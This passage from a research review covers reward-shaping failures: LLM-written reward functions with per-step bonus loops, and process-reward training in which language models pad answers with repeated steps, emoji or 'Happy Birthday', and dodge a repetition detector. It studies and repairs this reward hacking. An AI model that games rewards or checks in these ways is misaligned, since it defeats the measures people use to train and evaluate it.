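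All three systems select reward functions by how well the trained agents perform, so they should reject one with a reward cycle that keeps the agent from finishing the task. They could still accept one with a cycle that only delays the agent if the performance score doesn't depend on time.

### Diagnosing and repairing the model's rewards

Wang and colleagues studied why rewards written by language models fail. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. The reward function could store information during an episode, so the model could write one-time bonuses.

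One of the most damaging faults in the language model's reward functions was "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for the task. In one task, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One of the model's functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, these small rewards can add up to more than a goal reward of 1, so circling was probably the best policy under that function as well as the one the agent learned.

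The model also made errors about the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, it wrote bonuses too small to matter. The audit was qualitative, so it didn't measure how common each fault was.

Wang and colleagues explain that a bonus on every step adds up to more the longer the episode lasts, which favours taking long routes and delaying the end of the episode. Replacing it with a one-time bonus removes the reward cycle, although the agent may still make a detour to collect the bonus.

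To repair a reward, their system trains an agent for 500 episodes and checks its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the system warns the model of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model receives the warning, its own code and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After up to three rounds, a new agent trains for 3,000 episodes. The table shows success rates for six of the grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

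| Task | No shaping | Model's first attempt | After repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small room | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key and door, large room | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a row of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Gap in a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

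Neither author was consistently better, and in the last two tasks no shaping reward beat having none.

In one run in the large room, the model's first reward gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key. The agent could have earned 1 by holding the key forever, as much as for reaching the goal. It succeeded in 29% of the trial episodes. The model then removed the per-step bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the room than before, which raised the success rate to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and door and more rewards for exploring raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration rewards and added a penalty for staying still too long, and the agent reached 99% in the full training. That training was six times as long as a trial run, so the last improvement can't be attributed to the revision alone.

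Much of the benefit came from the list of mistakes to avoid, which includes adding per-step bonuses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, when the model received only the success rate and average reward, its revised rewards reached 69% in the large room and 12% in the row of rooms. With the list as well, they reached 88% and 71%. Adding the specific warnings raised these to 98% and 87%, but that last difference could be due to chance.

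The repairs mattered less in a second experiment, where the first prompt already contained a full description of the environment and the same general advice. Three language models repaired their rewards for the two tasks. The changes in success rate ranged from a 6 percentage point drop to a 16 point gain, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The warnings could also do harm. The hopping-robot task has no success condition, so the success rate was always zero and the reward-hacking warning appeared in every round. This led the model to remove useful reward terms. The resulting agents averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for just as long on the task's own reward.

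### Judging the behaviour from video

An agent can have a high success rate and still behave in ways nobody wanted. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, built RDA to catch such cases. In RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward with terms for them. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of the trained agent, scores each subtask, explains what went wrong, and then revises the subtasks and the reward.

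They tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid robot. They also ran Eureka with the same language model and computing budget. They measured the success rate and alignment, which is how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. To measure alignment, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos from 1 to 5. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
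|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success signal only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Policies trained with the hand-written rewards succeeded at least 93% of the time on seven of the 12 tabletop tasks. They stacked cubes in 99% of episodes, compared with 67% for RDA. Their average is low mainly because they rarely inserted a peg or rolled a ball to its target, and never plugged in a charger.

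In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot succeeded 95% of the time but threw the package, and alignment was only 0.29. With an early RDA reward, the robot always delivered the package but pushed it with its torso, and alignment was 0.30. GPT-5 detected this in the videos and multiplied the reward for moving the package by a score for how well both hands were placed, so the robot earned very little for moving the package without its hands. After further revisions, alignment rose to 0.68.

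These robots finished the task rather than getting caught in a loop, and the success check depended only on where the package ended up. Neither the success rate nor the episode length would have revealed the problem.

The alignment scores also need some caution. In the basketball task, RDA's alignment was a perfect 1.00 although its robots never scored a basket. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieved every goal, so it evidently misjudged these. Without basketball, RDA still leads Eureka on the humanoid tasks, but by 0.60 to 0.46 instead of 0.70 to 0.47.

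Rewarding subtasks also had a drawback in the basketball task. Lee and colleagues consistently found that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. They suggest giving the policy information about which subtask it is on, much as a reward machine does.

### An algorithm's reward in a designer's form

Reward functions written by language models look much like those written by people. They are typically weighted sums of terms that the agent receives on every step, with nothing to make the terms cancel when the agent returns to an earlier state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping term gives the agent something new to exploit.

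RDA's first reward for plugging in a charger can favor waiting over finishing the task. On every step, the robot receives 1.5 for holding the charger, up to 2 for having it near the socket, 8 for success and smaller amounts for five other things. A robot that holds the charger just outside the socket can collect about 6.6 per step. At the γ of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues used for these tasks, doing this forever gives a discounted total of about 132, while a single successful step gives at most 14.8. The robot therefore gets more reward by plugging in the charger if it can stay there and keep collecting, but more by waiting if success ends the episode. The prompt had asked for a one-time reward on success, which the code did not provide. The learned stage rewards for robot arms had the same weakness.

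Rewards like this can create loops, just as hand-written sums of bonuses can. Although an algorithm generates them, they lack the protection of a learned potential. They are easier to fix than a reward stored in a neural network, because a person can read the code, find a per-step bonus and delete it.

The comparisons with human-written rewards vary several things besides who wrote the reward, and the largest is search effort. RDA tried 20 reward functions for each tabletop task and 40 for each humanoid task, while each hand-written reward was a single fixed function. On two of the hardest tasks, RDA's average success rate was 0.20 with one candidate per round and 1.00 with eight. The hand-written rewards never succeeded on either task, so search effort may not explain the whole gap. But a person with 40 attempts and videos of each might have done much better.

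People also gave the models advice about reward design. Wang and colleagues' prompt included a list of mistakes, which covered how to fix positive reward cycles. None of the people who wrote the baselines by hand worked from that list.

Individual rewards also vary too much for one example to represent its author. In the large room, ten rewards that Claude Haiku wrote from the same description produced success rates with a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points. When Wang and colleagues trained agents ten times on one of those rewards, the standard deviation was 0.3. The 30 experts' rewards ranged from fully correct ones to ones that rewarded the agent for drinking forever.

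These studies show that a language model with a large search budget can write rewards that beat published human ones on many robot tasks. They also show that language models, like people, write bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly, but they can't show whether people or models do this more often. Booth and colleagues' check, which calculates the best policy under each reward, would work equally well on rewards from people and from models, but none of these experiments applied it to both.

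## Step rewards in the training of language-model agents

Language models can also be the agents that receive these rewards. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written or read so far, and an action is the next piece of text, such as a word, a step of reasoning or a call to a tool. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all training systems for language models set γ to 1, so a correct answer is worth the same after 500 steps as after 5. If every extra step earns a little reward, the model earns more by writing as many steps as it can.

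Designers can reward only the final answer, which a simple program can often check. They can also write checks for subgoals, such as reading the right document, or train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. Some process reward models learn from human judgements of individual steps, but these judgements are expensive, so researchers often generate the labels automatically.

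Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, automatically labelled the steps in solutions to maths problems. They cut each sample solution off after a given step and had a language model finish it eight times. The step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that merely repeats an earlier one therefore also counts as correct, because it doesn't stop the model from finishing the problem.

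### Models that repeat easy steps

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer plus a score of up to 1 for each step. The model's responses grew much longer, in both words and steps, and its accuracy fell. Asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word and still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole response earned 146.42, which required at least 142 steps, while a correct ten-step solution could have earned at most 15.

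This is not strictly a positive reward cycle, because the model never returns to an earlier state. Everything it has written stays in the state, so the scoring model has the information it would need to reward each step only once, but it still gave repeated steps a positive score. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by adding nonsense steps to correct solutions or repeating a step from the middle. Both changes raised the total reward. A fixed penalty for each step did not solve the problem, because repeating a step still raises the total reward if the step scores more than the penalty.

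They tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and an emoji that scores 0.2 gets −0.7. Adding steps can therefore never raise the total, although the reward now slightly favors fewer steps.

The other repair, called Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last receives only the reward for the answer. Suppose five steps score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Their rewards, excluding the one for the answer, are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, which add up to 0.98. This total equals the first step's score however many steps follow.

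The proof of policy invariance does not apply here, because the subtraction is in the opposite order from potential-based shaping and the total of the step rewards depends on a step that the model wrote. But that total is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer. In training, each step is evaluated by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. This sum equals the step's own score plus the reward for the answer, so a good step in the middle still gets credit.

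| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| With raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% |
| With normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% |
| With normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% |
| With clipping | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The repairs removed the damage, but even the best combination did less than one percentage point better than rewarding the final answer alone. Normalising the scores, which puts them on a common scale, only delayed the collapse. An experimenter who stopped after two epochs would have thought normalisation had worked, much as in Knox and Stone's experiments with a car on a hill.

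### Replacing the sum with the minimum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame adding up step rewards. Their method, PURE, scores a response by its lowest step reward. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, their sum is 1.6, and ten more steps at 0.5 would raise it to 6.6. The minimum is −0.6 in both cases, so the model can raise its score only by fixing or avoiding the bad step. Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame.

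Their process reward model learned from human labels, so its failures can't come from the automatic labelling that Gao and colleagues used. When they summed its scores, the model they were training learned to write general thoughts about a problem without solving it, because such thoughts scored well and calculations risked a mistake. An agent that collects subtask rewards without finishing its task behaves similarly.

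They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 maths problems and tested it on five benchmarks, where it averaged 39.5% before training. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and the average had fallen to around 30% by step 80. When they used the minimum step score instead, the best saved version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers, which a program checked. On one benchmark, the model trained with step scores also reached the same accuracy as the model rewarded only for final answers in about 30% of the training steps.

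Combining the minimum with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of this lead comes from one benchmark, on which the combination scored 82.5% and the other two methods 60%. The three methods' averages on the other four benchmarks are within one point of each other. The combination also led by at least two points with two other starting models, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than it appears from the 53.3% average. Adding the same answer checks to the summed scores did not prevent the collapse.

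The minimum rule also failed when the researchers used it without answer checks. Around training step 270, the step rewards kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scoring model evaluates each step without information about whether more will follow, so it does not penalise a harmless opening with no solution after it. Using the minimum probably adds to the problem, because each further step could lower it.

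Small choices in the training algorithm also affected length. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward to measure whether a response is better than usual, and computes that baseline from other responses to the same problem. One way of computing the baseline penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single, very long step.

Repetition also returned in a run that combined step scores with answer checks, after the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried using a hand-written measure of repetition to deny such responses the reward for a correct answer, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the measure did not detect.

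Step rewards can make responses longer or shorter, depending on how the step scores are combined. Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), list both adding needless steps and taking too few as known ways to exploit these rewards.

### The same subgoals, rewarded once or repeatedly

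*ViStep-RL* provides the best controlled comparison of two forms of step reward. Its agents see a series of images one at a time, use tools to examine them, save notes and answer a question at the end. In one task, an agent reads the text in several pictures and must later say which picture contained a given word. Hand-written rules turn each task into a graph of subgoals. After every action, a program checks which subgoals have valid evidence and all their prerequisites in place. The agent's progress is the share of subgoals that pass.

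The researchers trained the same 3-billion-parameter model in several ways with the same budget. In one version, the reward after each action was the change in the agent's progress. In another, it was the agent's current progress, even when nothing had changed. A third version had no progress reward and kept only a penalty for errors, including wrong answers.

Suppose an agent completes a subgoal at step t of an episode that ends at step T. If the reward at each step is the agent's current progress, that subgoal is counted at every step from t to T, which is T − t + 1 times. In a 16-action episode with ten equal subgoals, a subgoal completed at action 4 earns 0.1 thirteen times, for a total of 1.3, while an answer given at the last action earns 0.1. If the reward is only the change in progress, each earns 0.1 once.

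| Progress reward | Episodes fully completed (of 500) | Subgoals passed (same episodes) | Episodes fully completed (200 held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current progress after every action | 22.6% | 49.4% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% |
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 51.8% | 15.5% |

An episode counted as fully completed only if it passed every subgoal, including the answer. Rewarding changes in progress beat rewarding current progress by 3.2 percentage points (16 episodes; 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 5.6 points). A person wrote the rules behind both rewards, so the difference comes from the form of the reward. The other comparisons in the table are weaker. Rewarding changes beat using no progress reward by only 10 episodes out of 500, and agents without a progress reward passed more subgoals overall. An agent trained with a random dependency graph completed 24.6% of episodes,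 so the exact structure of the subgoals may not have mattered much. All these results come from a single random seed.

The experiment does not show that agents learned to delay. The theory of reward cycles concerns the total reward in an episode, but *ViStep-RL* weights each action by its immediate reward. When that reward is the agent's current progress, even a useless action earns a positive reward after the first subgoal is complete, so training makes the action more likely. If the usual penalty for errors applied, training would also have reinforced some errors. With five of ten subgoals complete, for example, a failed tool call would earn 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Reinforcing such actions could by itself explain the lower completion rate.

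Episode lengths would help settle the question, but the supplement gives them only for a larger model with 7 billion parameters. That model averaged 15.8 actions per episode after supervised training on examples, and 15.0 after further training with the change in progress as the reward. The supplement gives no episode lengths for agents rewarded with their current progress after every action.

Repeated actions alone would not be proof either. In one episode, the 7-billion-parameter model searched its notes 11 times in a row and found nothing, because it had saved them under different labels from the one it was searching for. It had not yet been trained on these tasks, so no reward had taught it to keep trying.

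The larger model also benefited from subgoal rewards. When trained with updates to individual actions, it completed 60.0% of 200 episodes with the graph reward and 53.5% with a reward for the final answer alone. But the final-answer reward credited only the action that gave the answer, which is a weak way to use a final reward. The graph reward is loop-neutral, but it is not policy-invariant because an unfinished episode keeps partial credit.

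### Other ways to score an agent's steps

*ViStep-RL* contrasts its approach with two others. AgentPRM (2025) learns step rewards by continuing an episode from a given point and recording how well it turns out. Verifiable Process Rewards (2026) scores intermediate actions with a task oracle, a program that can identify the right actions. With either method, the designer can still reward the full score at every step or only the change in score from the previous step.

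In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model for household tasks and robot-arm control, with rewards for subgoals and for desirable behaviour. It succeeded in 65.2% of the household tasks and 48.3% of the robot-arm tasks, 8.4 and 19.4 percentage points better than GPT-4o, a much larger model. The training also included supervised learning on specially prepared data, so these gains can't be credited to the subgoal rewards alone.

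A stronger "teacher" model can also guide every word the agent writes. In on-policy distillation, the agent makes its own attempt, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. The agent has no separate scoring model to exploit, but it will copy the teacher's mistakes.

### Collecting step rewards without doing better at the task

Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, recommends distillation after hand-written step rewards went wrong in two projects. One project trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search tool. The reward combined a score for overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for an answer that the retrieved text supported, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed tool calls.

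By training step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Verma says that the agent had learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked well supported. The log for step 1,000 confirms the second part, with a support score of about 88%, but it shows only about one search per question. The agent was therefore exploiting the reward without repeating a rewarded action. It later began to write extremely long responses, and training collapsed. Doubling the length limit only delayed the collapse.

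Verma fixed this by multiplying the four extra terms by a factor that is 0 for a wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a fully correct one. A wrong answer with good support then received no extra reward. The factor also scales the penalties, so the agent receives no penalty for a repeated search if its answer is wrong.

When Verma removed all four extra reward terms and rewarded only the answer, the agent searched far too much. Searches were neither rewarded nor penalized in that run. The hand-written search penalty had probably been limiting them, but about 250 steps in, Verma paused the run meant to test that penalty on its own.

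The other project trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software. When the model earned a reward only for passing the tests, its output shrank to about four tokens within 30 training steps. Verma then made several changes, including small rewards for running commands and editing code. Training stayed stable for 146 steps, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

Verma concludes that the rewards taught the model to look busy instead of repairing bugs. But the average reward stayed flat, at 0.196 early in the run and 0.181 at the end. It should have risen if the model was getting better at collecting rewards for activity, so the model may have learned very little. Verma also warns that a web agent could fill in the same form fields forever, but gives no data from a run in which this happened.

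Verma also notes that if steps are rewarded only after a success, an agent that fails every attempt receives no step rewards and has nothing to learn from. Verma therefore suggests rewarding progress that a program can confirm, such as a correct value in a form field, instead of rewarding typing in the field. This improves what is rewarded, but does not limit how often the agent can earn the reward. If the agent can clear the field and fill it in again, the designer still needs a one-time reward or a difference of potentials.

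### Where the score comes from and how it is used

Gao and colleagues kept learned scores as the source of the step reward and changed its form. *ViStep-RL* did the same with hand-written checks.

| Source of the step reward | Full amount at every step | Differences only | No step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scores (Gao and colleagues, maths accuracy) | 11.2% | 30.7% | 30.6% |
| Hand-written checks (*ViStep-RL*, completed episodes) | 22.6% | 25.8% | 23.8% |

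The form of the reward mattered in both experiments. They used different tasks, models, reward sizes and training algorithms, so the much larger drop in the top row does not show that learned scores are more dangerous. Cheng and colleagues compared learned step scores with a program that checked only final answers, so both the source and the frequency of the reward differed. To isolate the effect of the source, an experimenter would have to train the same agent once with hand-written checks and once with learned scores, rewarding the same steps and combining the rewards in the same way.

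Whether a step reward is learned or hand-written can still affect which steps it wrongly rewards. A learned scorer may accept an emoji or "Happy Birthday" as a good step, and taking differences or minimums of its scores does not correct that mistake. A hand-written check for a specific piece of evidence would reject both, but a check for a command or a mouse click could be just as easy to satisfy. Either way, the designer has to check what earns the reward as well as whether the agent can collect it again.

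### From text to grid worlds and robots

Repeated rewards add up the same way in text as in a grid. Language models trained on the grid-world boat race ended up moving back and forth, as ordinary agents did.

The frequency and speed of such failures probably do not carry over to language models. Language models usually train without discounting, so extra steps do not reduce the value of the final answer, whereas a robot trained with discounting loses some of its final reward's value by delaying. A robot's movements also take time and can fail, while a language model can easily add sentences until it reaches its length limit.

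A language model also starts reinforcement learning with more learned behaviour than a robot that moves at random. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes that this existing behaviour limits what the model will explore. The model can already write filler and repeat itself, so training only has to make it do so more often, which may be why Cheng and colleagues saw a collapse within five updates. The robot may have to lift and replace a block by chance many times before it learns that the loop earns a reward.
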